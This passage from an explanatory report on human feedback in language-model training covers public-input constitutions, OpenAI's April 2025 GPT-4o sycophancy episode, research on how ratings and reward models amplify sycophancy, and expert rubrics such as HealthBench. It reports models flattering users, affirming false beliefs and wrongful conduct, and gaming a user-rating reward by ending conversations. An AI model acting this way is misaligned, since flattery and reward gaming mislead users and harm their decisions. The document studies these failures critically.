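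The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. This can happen easily in a small group. If four of seven people call a prompt harmless and three call it harmful, removing two inconsistent people from the four changes the verdict to harmful, 3–2.

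Noise of this kind does not simply average out. This is the researchers' main reply to the view that existing methods can cope with it. They also say the inconsistency was not due to careless annotators, because it persisted among people who had passed attention checks. They could not predict the inconsistency from demographic, political or psychological traits, so a developer could not easily screen for it when hiring.

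The 18.6% figure shows that the verdicts depend heavily on whose ratings are counted, but not that the new verdicts are right. Someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

They also concede that many feedback tasks probably do measure stable preferences, particularly where one answer is clearly better than another. This distinction roughly matches the one between feedback collected to improve capability and feedback collected for value alignment. An annotator who prefers a correct summary to a garbled one today will very likely do so next month, but may waver over whether a neutral answer about abortion is balanced or evasive. However, "helpful" is also open to interpretation, and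 some questions about values are easy, such as whether to provide bomb-making instructions. The researchers base their concession on general findings about judgment, and their experiments did not compare the two kinds of task directly.

### From answers to rules

Anthropic's own researchers wrote its constitution, the list of principles that had replaced human judgments of harm. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried having members of the public write one. Huang, Liao and colleagues (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted online on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after voting on 30.

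They submitted 1,127 statements. The researchers removed those that were duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275. One casualty was "The AI should report illegal activity", which they considered beyond what a constitution could make the model do. To choose among the rest, they used software that sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and gave each statement a score:

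$$\text{score} = P(\text{agree in group A}) \times P(\text{agree in group B})$$

The effective cut-off was 0.723. If 95% of group A and 40% of group B agree with a statement, its score is 0.38 and it fails, even if group A is large enough that most people overall support it. If both groups support a statement equally, it needs about 85% support in each to pass.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 paper, describes the project as a welcome step towards more democratic alignment, but also as "a kind of rule by the majority". The formula partly meets this objection because it gives each of the two large groups something close to a veto. It gives much less protection to a small minority spread across both groups. If a tenth of each group objects to a statement and everyone else agrees, the statement scores 0.81 and passes.

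The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's own, but put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

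| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating by annotators | 6 | 8 |

The public model was less biased than the other model in all nine social categories of a standard test. It was also more likely to answer questions that evidence could settle. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer. It declined questions about political opinions more often. Annotators found no clear difference in helpfulness. The public's choice of values therefore changed the model's behaviour without a measurable loss of capability, though Huang and colleagues had no direct test of whether either model followed its constitution. They also gave the models no rule for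 resolving conflicts between principles.

OpenAI asked the public about rules it had already written in its Model Spec, which defines how the company wants its models to behave (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*, 2025). OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts where the right behaviour was open to dispute, and explained their choices. Participants did not have to read the Spec.

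A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure probably overstates support for the Spec slightly, because OpenAI had earlier trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and some of the agreement may come from that training.

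Where people and the ranking model disagreed, a researcher or another model drafted changes to the Spec, and OpenAI reviewed them internally. One change it adopted concerned political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of OpenAI's announcement, the old text allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups. The new text allows political content for a broad audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of the topic, politician or party.

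OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals. Many participants wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular audiences, but the company rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted its existing intentions but postponed it until it had done more work on safeguards.

### Who had the last word

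Projects like these are open to the charge of misattribution, Coyne's term for describing a feedback project in a way that does not match its design. In the most serious version, "responsibility laundering", a company keeps control but seems to pass some of the blame for any harm to the people it consulted.

Community Alignment and PRISM did not set rules for any model, so the charge hardly applies to them. PRISM's researchers also bluntly acknowledged its limits, calling participation in such work "thin" because participants seldom share in the profits. Whether the charge holds for the other two projects depends on who made each decision.

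| Decision | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's study |
|---|---|---|
| What to discuss | Participants, after 21 example statements from the researchers | OpenAI |
| What the rules say | Participants, with merging and rewording by the researchers | OpenAI's researchers or a model |
| Which rules to accept | Participants' votes, with a cut-off chosen by the researchers | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
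| Where the rules apply | An experimental model | The Model Spec |

Participants in Anthropic's project had real authority, but the full set of rules they produced governed only a research model. The researchers acknowledged that they had considerable influence through moderation and the cut-off, and they listed each choice that could have affected the outcome. Coyne reads the project as giving a representative body at least some authority. That is a fair reading of the experiment, but the experiment did not commit Anthropic to using the public's constitution for its products.

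Participants in OpenAI's study supplied evidence about what people want, and the company decided how to respond. The change it adopted to its rule on political content mainly clarified an existing permission. On tailored political content, many participants wanted something OpenAI thought dangerous, and the company followed its own view. OpenAI also said in advance that it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules.

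Whether this counts as misattribution depends on which of OpenAI's statements one reads. In the announcement, OpenAI candidly lists "legitimacy concerns" among the study's limitations, gives reasons for the rejections and admits that nobody checked the final proposals with the participants. In notes on CoVal, a follow-up dataset with scoring criteria drawn from the public, it says the criteria represent the people surveyed and "not OpenAI". But in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it says that mechanisms like this one help "keep humanity in control" of how AI behaviour is shaped. Coyne's charge seems justified here, because a thousand people are not in control if the company can decline their proposals.

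The rejection may still have been the right decision. Participants judged single answers, and someone who likes one well-targeted campaign letter may not approve of millions of them, each written for one voter. OpenAI makes much the same point, and it is a good reason not to treat the rankings as a vote. But Coyne thinks binding public input is most appropriate for political controversies, because reasonable people disagree and the results affect everyone. To give the public that authority, OpenAI would have had to explain the risks to a representative group, ask them about the actual proposal and commit to accepting the result.

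## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People can give feedback on a language model without joining a study. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for its replies, and about 500 million people used it every week in April 2025. That month, OpenAI used users' ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, hoping to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a tendency to say what pleases users instead of what is true or good for them.

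### Release and withdrawal

OpenAI published a short account on 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, for things like whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it.

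The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially assessed that together these changes weakened its main reward, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings probably made the shift larger. It did not publish the weights of the rewards or separate results for each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, and report that OpenAI's own teams blamed the weight given to exchanges users had liked.

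The update had gone through the usual checks before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it and, according to four employees, came back daily more often |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy before release | None existed at OpenAI |

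Accounts differ on what the expert testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the sycophancy. In either case, OpenAI had to choose between good figures and the testers' unease, and it later described its decision to go with the figures as "the wrong call".

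OpenAI released the update over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of unearned praise. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, the model replied that it had potential. OpenAI also found more serious problems, such as replies that fuelled anger or urged people to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

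### Approval now, harm later

A rating records how someone feels just after reading a reply. Suppose a user really does want to put their savings into a soggy cereal café. If the model praises the idea, the user may press thumbs-up within seconds. If the café fails a year later, the training data won't include the loss, because nobody goes back to change the rating. A candid reply would briefly disappoint the user, who could rate it down at once, but they would never notice the money it saved them.

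Developers can still train on such ratings if another reward counts strongly enough against flattery. Here is an invented example with two possible replies. The main reward gives the candid reply 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6. The reward based on user ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$, the total is:

$$\text{total} = (1 - w) \times \text{main reward} + w \times \text{user rating}$$

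| Weight of user ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply | How often the trained model flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 83% |

The main reward scores the candid reply 0.2 higher than the flattering one in every row, so nobody has decided that flattery is acceptable. The flattering reply gets the higher combined score once the weight on the ratings passes about 0.29, well below half, because the ratings score it 0.5 higher, more than twice the main reward's margin for the candid reply.

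The last column is calculated by assuming that the model flattered 20% of the time before training, and that training finds the best balance between reward and the penalty for drift. The strength of the penalty, $\beta$, is 0.05. Training then multiplies the odds of a flattering reply by $e^{(F - C)/\beta}$, where $F$ and $C$ are the totals for the flattering and candid replies. With a weight of 0.5, $F - C$ is 0.15, so the odds are multiplied by about 20.

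Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia proved a general version of this in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). For a given prompt, training makes agreement with a user's false belief more common exactly when agreement is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ among the starting model's replies, where $r$ is the reward. They also tested how often public reward models favour agreement, using 64 replies that went along with the user's error and 64 that corrected it for each question. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the best-scoring of a larger number of replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

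Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, since people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer replies that share it. They did not test this. If they are right, thumbs ratings are especially prone to the bias, because they always come from the person who wrote the prompt. By contrast, InstructGPT's annotators mostly ranked replies to other people's prompts.

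### Hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Meta and reports the reward weights. The researchers used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. They trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts, and combined it with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). The three rewards applied to separate sets of prompts, so they were not added together in quite the same way as in the invented example.

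| Weight of predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The model became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. It also learned to end conversations for no reason, because users often give a heart when they say goodbye. When hearts had the highest weight, it sometimes answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Han and colleagues describe the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. The experiment shows that a reward from users can easily conflict with the judgement of trained annotators, but they did not measure sycophancy, so it does not show that hearts made the model agree with false beliefs.

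### What earlier comparisons rewarded

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had already found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To look for a cause, they had GPT-4 describe how the two replies in each of 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a statistical model to predict from these differences which reply the annotator had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, though not always the best. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and annotators also favoured truthful replies.

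In another experiment, a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Human annotators also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's message, so a wish to be flattered is unlikely to explain their mistakes. The researchers did not let them look anything up. Some may have shared the misconception, and others may have trusted the more convincing reply because they didn't know the answer.

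Only some kinds of sycophancy increased while Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, and the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. By the end of fine-tuning on sample answers, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine model-benchmark pairs, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest rise after fine-tuning came from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a stage that uses no human judgements. OLMo 3 sided with users' stated opinions 82% of the time before this stage and 94% afterwards.

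A difficulty with much of this research is that agreeing with someone who is right is not sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore sorted users' claims by whether they deserved agreement. They then looked at how often the preferred reply was more agreeable than its rival, minus how often it was less agreeable:

| Users' claims | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
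|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct claims of fact | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On average, raters only weakly prefer replies that agree with the user, and much of that preference is justified. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where people strongly preferred replies that sided with them on moral and personal matters when they were wrong. Of the three groups of raters, Arena's visitors are the most like ChatGPT users who rate replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Anthropic's annotators also judged replies to their own messages, but they were doing a job and probably had less at stake.

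These results make it unlikely that a developer could eliminate sycophancy just by ignoring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They do not rule out user ratings as a cause of the April update's sycophancy, because the three open models learned from fixed sets of preference pairs, whereas OpenAI added ratings from a live product to a model whose main reward had been restraining sycophancy.

### Sycophancy since the update

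The most widely reported measurements come from a study that Myra Cheng and others at Stanford University published in *Science* in March 2026. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5, according to Futurism. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) reports that the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases where the forum had decided the poster was wrong. The models also endorsed irresponsible conduct 47% of the time when given more than 6,500 descriptions of it, according to HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026).

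Reddit users may be harsher than a fair judge would be, so some of this gap could be kindness. The second half of the study, in which about 2,400 people talked to a chatbot about personal conflicts, is more troubling. Those who got an over-affirming chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise, yet people trusted such chatbots more. A thumbs-up would have reflected that trust but not the effect on the other person in the quarrel. Making the tone of the replies more neutral while keeping their content the same made no difference, so toning down a chatbot's gushing style would not be enough.

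Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. This fits OpenAI's remark that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. A *Nature* paper from April 2026 by Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher reports that training models to be warm can also increase sycophancy and reduce accuracy.

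Sycophancy scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that a model's measured sycophancy can change substantially when the user phrases the same point as a question instead of an assertion. Most tests also rely on an automatic judge that nobody has checked against human judgments of sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did check theirs, and it matched human labels about 92% of the time.

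### What OpenAI changed

In its second account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when trial users like the model. It also planned to give expert testers' opinions more weight, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to explain known limitations when it announces an update.

OpenAI was vaguer about user ratings. In its first account, it said it would revise how it used feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This would help only if satisfaction were measured by something other than how often users return. Trial users had returned to the sycophantic version more often, so a reward based on daily use would also have favoured it.

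Outside critics focused on the ratings and on OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected thumbs data for years, had apparently never used it this way before. He thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the figures over its testers. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that expert testers should have a veto, and pointed out that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs as a reward. He also quoted Ryan Lowe, a co-author of the InstructGPT paper who had since left OpenAI, as saying that including thumbs-up data at all is risky.

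Researchers have since suggested less drastic remedies. Shapira and colleagues would lower the reward for replies that agree with a false belief, by just enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. This requires a program that reliably detects such agreement, even when it is only implied. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted hearts only for replies that already score well on helpfulness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues would rebalance preference data so that it does not reward agreement when users need correcting.

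In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and that some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily use 5% by the end of the year. By late November OpenAI was letting customers choose a personality, such as "candid" or "friendly".

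By then OpenAI also faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The *New York Times* had found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The April update lasted only a few days, so these cases are not evidence about it in particular. OpenAI had been receiving strange emails from enthralled users since March.

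### Values or measurement

The update can be seen as a failure to measure quality. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and the company added the ratings to make a better product. But the ratings were a poor measure of reply quality, as ROUGE had been for summaries. A test for sycophancy could have caught the problem, and Sharma and colleagues had released one in 2023. On this view, honesty is part of quality, because someone who asks whether a business plan is sound wants to know the answer, and a flattering reply gets it wrong.

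But the *Science* study suggests that even a perfect measure of what users like at the time would have favoured some flattery. To call those replies bad, a developer has to decide that a user's savings, or the feelings of the user's friend, matter more than the user's pleasure in the reply. The technology executive Emmett Shear, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks user ratings are different in kind from other rewards, because a model that learns to cheat on them does so by manipulating people, while one that learns to cheat on a mathematics test produces answers that turn out to be wrong.

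Poor measurement is the better explanation of how the model became sycophantic, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted that. It explains the release less well, because testers had raised doubts and the company decided that users' approval counted for more. It does not explain why OpenAI then restored the version from late March, which was also too sycophantic, as chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged at the time. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept that version because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. A better test could have measured how much the version flattered people, but OpenAI would still have had to decide how much flattery to accept in exchange for those gains.

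## Expert feedback and rubrics, 2025 to 2026

Developers can now use verifiable rewards, which a program computes, to produce the kind of gains in mathematics and coding that OpenAI was unwilling to lose in April 2025. This method needs little human feedback. Human feedback is still needed for tasks that no program can check, such as advising someone with chest pain. An ordinary annotator may not recognise good advice either, so developers have turned to experts. They often ask the experts to write down what a good answer contains instead of choosing the best answer.

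### What a program can check

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes two models that show how the work now divides. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason from rewards based on fixed rules. It earned a reward when its final answer to a mathematics problem matched the known answer, or when a program it wrote passed a set of tests. It earned an equally weighted reward for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. The researchers gave R1-Zero no human-written solutions to imitate because they suspected that human habits of reasoning would limit it. During training, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American high-school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

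R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. People were more involved in making the second model, R1. Annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural style, a language model rewrote more of it in the same way, and people checked the results. The researchers also added a reward for the share of words in the right language. The reward slightly lowered scores on a coding test, but they kept it because people found the output easier to read.

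For general requests, the researchers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that had been compared by an earlier DeepSeek model rather than by people. The harmlessness model was trained on 106,000 prompts with answers marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines. The helpfulness score covered only the final answer, while the harmlessness score also covered the reasoning.

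DeepSeek used these learned rewards only for the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. With longer training, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming contests. OpenAI's summaries had also got worse when the model was over-optimised for a learned reward. The DeepSeek researchers kept learned reward models out of the reasoning tasks for the same reason.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the final stage | R1 |
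|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 95.9% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| Preferred answers to general requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Preferred answers to hard requests (ArenaHard) | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

Rules alone had produced nearly all of R1's mathematical ability, and the later stages mostly made its answers more likeable. The last two rows somewhat overstate R1's performance, because a version of GPT-4 judged both tests and the researchers had used ArenaHard's judging instructions to create the helpfulness data.

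The rules also did not cover some reasoning tasks. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to check automatically. It also acknowledged that a reliable reward for writing is difficult to build, and used human-made examples for such tasks.

### What developers disclose

Other leading developers have become less open about where they still use people. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) examined the documents that companies had published up to August 2025 about six families of models: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. He graded each family from 0 to 4 on ten questions, such as who chose the goals and how the company hired its annotators. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had ever given detailed answers, and only in their early projects. The reports on Claude 4 and GPT-5 do not explain whether or how the companies used human feedback.

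Commercial secrecy is an obvious explanation, but Chalkidis suggests three others: developers' attention had moved to reasoning, images and agents; there may have been little new to report about human feedback; and models were supplying more of the feedback themselves, as in Constitutional AI. In 2024 and 2025, Meta and Alibaba acknowledged that most of their data for this kind of training came from models.

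The silence also harms the people who do the work. Journalists have reported since 2023 that companies outsource much of it to workers in poorer countries, but the documents in the survey do not mention this. In 2026, however, Anthropic included a section on crowd workers in its report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and again in its report on Claude Opus 5, which suggests that paid annotators still have some part in the process.

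### HealthBench

The best-documented recent use of expert judgment is in HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in May 2025 to measure how well models answer questions about health. It has 5,000 conversations, each with a rubric that lists criteria and assigns points to them. The rubrics contain about 48,000 criteria. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), 262 physicians took part, and a criterion can be worth from −10 to +10 points. Criteria with negative points describe things that the answer should not contain.

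Physicians wrote most of HealthBench's criteria to fit a single conversation each, but 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used a large part of HealthBench to grade the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. About 85% of the criteria in that part were specific to one conversation, and about 30% described content to avoid. The median summary had 12 criteria to meet.

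A language model, GPT-4.1, does the grading. It reads the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, decides whether the answer meets that criterion, and then does the same for the next one in a separate request. Suppose someone writes that their 68-year-old father is sweating, has had a tight chest for half an hour and thinks it is indigestion. A model replies in plain words that it could be indigestion or his heart, that only tests can tell, and that he should take an antacid and call an ambulance if the tightness has not gone in 20 minutes. A rubric for this conversation, with invented criteria and points, might look like this:

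| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | No | 0 |
| Says that nobody can rule out a heart attack without tests | +6 | Yes | +6 |
| Uses language that a worried relative can follow | +3 | Yes | +3 |
| Suggests waiting to see whether the symptoms pass | −8 | Yes | −8 |

The reply earns 1 of 19 possible points. An annotator might have preferred it to a curt "Call an ambulance" for its warmth and detail, but the curt reply earns at least 10 points. The rubric also shows why the reply scored so low.

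To check its grader, GPT-4.1, OpenAI had physicians make 60,896 judgments about whether answers met the 34 consensus criteria. The grader's macro F1 score against these judgments was 0.709, where 1 would be a perfect match. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them that often, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44 because the measure gives equal weight to "met" and "not met". *Does the Citation Matter?* repeated the check on a sample and got 0.707.

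Whether 0.709 is good depends on how often physicians agree with each other. At least one physician disagreed with the others in 22.5% of cases, and the physicians' macro F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the subject. OpenAI concluded that the model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, later found a less favourable result on 52 of the original conversations, where model graders scored 0.67 against the physicians and the physicians scored 0.73 against each other.

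Expertise and precise criteria did not produce especially high agreement. Two physicians on *JHealthBench-L* gave the same verdict on 75.6% of items, for a chance-corrected agreement of 0.51. The raw rate is slightly below that between OpenAI's researchers and annotators on Reddit summaries in 2020. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but physicians can evidently disagree even about whether a response meets a single medical criterion.

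### Values in the criteria

Some of these judgments are about values, although a rubric can make them look like medical facts. Suppose one in 50 people with certain symptoms needs emergency care. Sending them all to hospital means 49 needless trips for every emergency caught. A physician who thinks a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as a needless trip will want the model to send everyone, but one who thinks it is 20 times as bad will not. Even if they agree completely about the medicine, one may award points for "Tells the user to go to hospital" and the other may deduct them.

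Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify the requirements in the consensus criteria as factual, procedural or normative. By majority vote, 70% were normative, meaning they concerned what an answer ought to be like. This is a rough estimate, because the individual models classified between 71% and 91% as normative. Criteria with more normative language led to slightly more disagreement between physicians, but this explained only about 1% of the variation.

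Disagreement also varied by subject. It was 19.2% for hedging (how a model expresses uncertainty), 25.8% for emergency referrals, and 30% for whether the model should ask for more information. Physicians disagreed about as often when the medicine itself was uncertain (13.4%) as when nothing was uncertain (13.2%), but they disagreed 28% of the time when a conversation lacked information or had ambiguous wording. They seem to mostly agree on how a model should express real medical uncertainty, and better-written test conversations would probably remove some of the other disagreements.

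Physicians differed little in overall strictness, with the identity of the physician explaining only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. This does not rule out lasting differences in values, because a cautious physician could be strict about emergencies and lenient about everything else, and so look average overall. Nearly all cases had only two graders and nobody graded the same case twice, so the data cannot separate a considered difference of opinion from a careless mistake.

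*GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival test, objects that the people who wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria gave no transparent reason for putting one above another. It instead generates criteria automatically from official clinical guidelines and the evidence behind them. That would make a dosage criterion easier to defend. It would help less with deciding when to call an ambulance, because the committee that wrote the guideline also had to decide how many needless trips were acceptable.

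In Coyne's terms, physicians are witnesses to the facts, and their training makes them good ones. It gives them less authority to decide how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary trip, since patients and health services bear the consequences of both. In a 2026 study by researchers at Oxford, most of the clinical reviewers thought that urging unnecessary emergency care was unlikely to harm the patient. They may be right about the patient's health, but their judgment leaves out the bill, the patient's fear and the longer wait for other patients.

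### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric that can grade a finished model can also train one. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, present this as a middle way between automatic checks, which suit few tasks, and comparisons, which can reward superficial features such as length. The researchers, at Scale AI, had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from. Each criterion is essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In one version of the method, a second model checks the criteria one by one, and the reward is:

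$$r = \frac{w_1 c_1 + w_2 c_2 + \dots + w_k c_k}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_k}$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, and $w$ is the criterion's weight, which is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for a pitfall. A verifiable reward is the special case with one criterion, "the answer is correct".

The researchers word pitfalls positively, as things the answer avoids, so an answer that falls into one fails to earn points rather than having points deducted. With the ambulance as essential, the uncertainty as important and the plain language as optional, the chest-pain reply scores (0.7 + 0.3) / 2.9 = 0.34. With negative points, the same reply scored only 1/19, or 0.05. The wording of a pitfall therefore affects how much a dangerous suggestion lowers an answer's score.

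In the other version, the second model reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. This version worked better overall. Gunjal and colleagues used it to train a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, and tested the model on 1,000 others.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Score from a judge with no rubric | 23.9% |
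| Score from a judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly helped, but the physicians' rubrics were no better than those a model wrote from reference answers. Rubrics written without a reference answer did worse, so experts are still needed. These results suggest that a developer may be able to ask an expert for one good answer and have a model write the criteria.

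The test somewhat favours rubrics, because the researchers trained and graded the model on the same kind of criteria. In their main experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the results, so the trained model may have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o mini in particular scores highly. But rubric training on science questions also improved scores by up to 7% in relative terms on a multiple-choice science test, where the choice of judge matters much less.

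The weights made surprisingly little difference. Removing the four labels from model-written rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. The researchers suspect that models are bad at guessing which mistakes to warn against. If so, physicians' experience should matter most in writing the pitfalls.

Rubrics have also begun to supplement automatic checks where those exist. A check on the final answer accepts a correct result reached by bad reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematics, and reports that combining rubric rewards with rewards from automatic checks worked better than using either alone.

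### Errors that no criterion mentions

Suppose the model corrects its chest-pain reply but also tells the father to chew ten times the usual dose of aspirin. The reply would still earn all 19 points because no criterion mentions the dose, a weakness similar to one in ROUGE.

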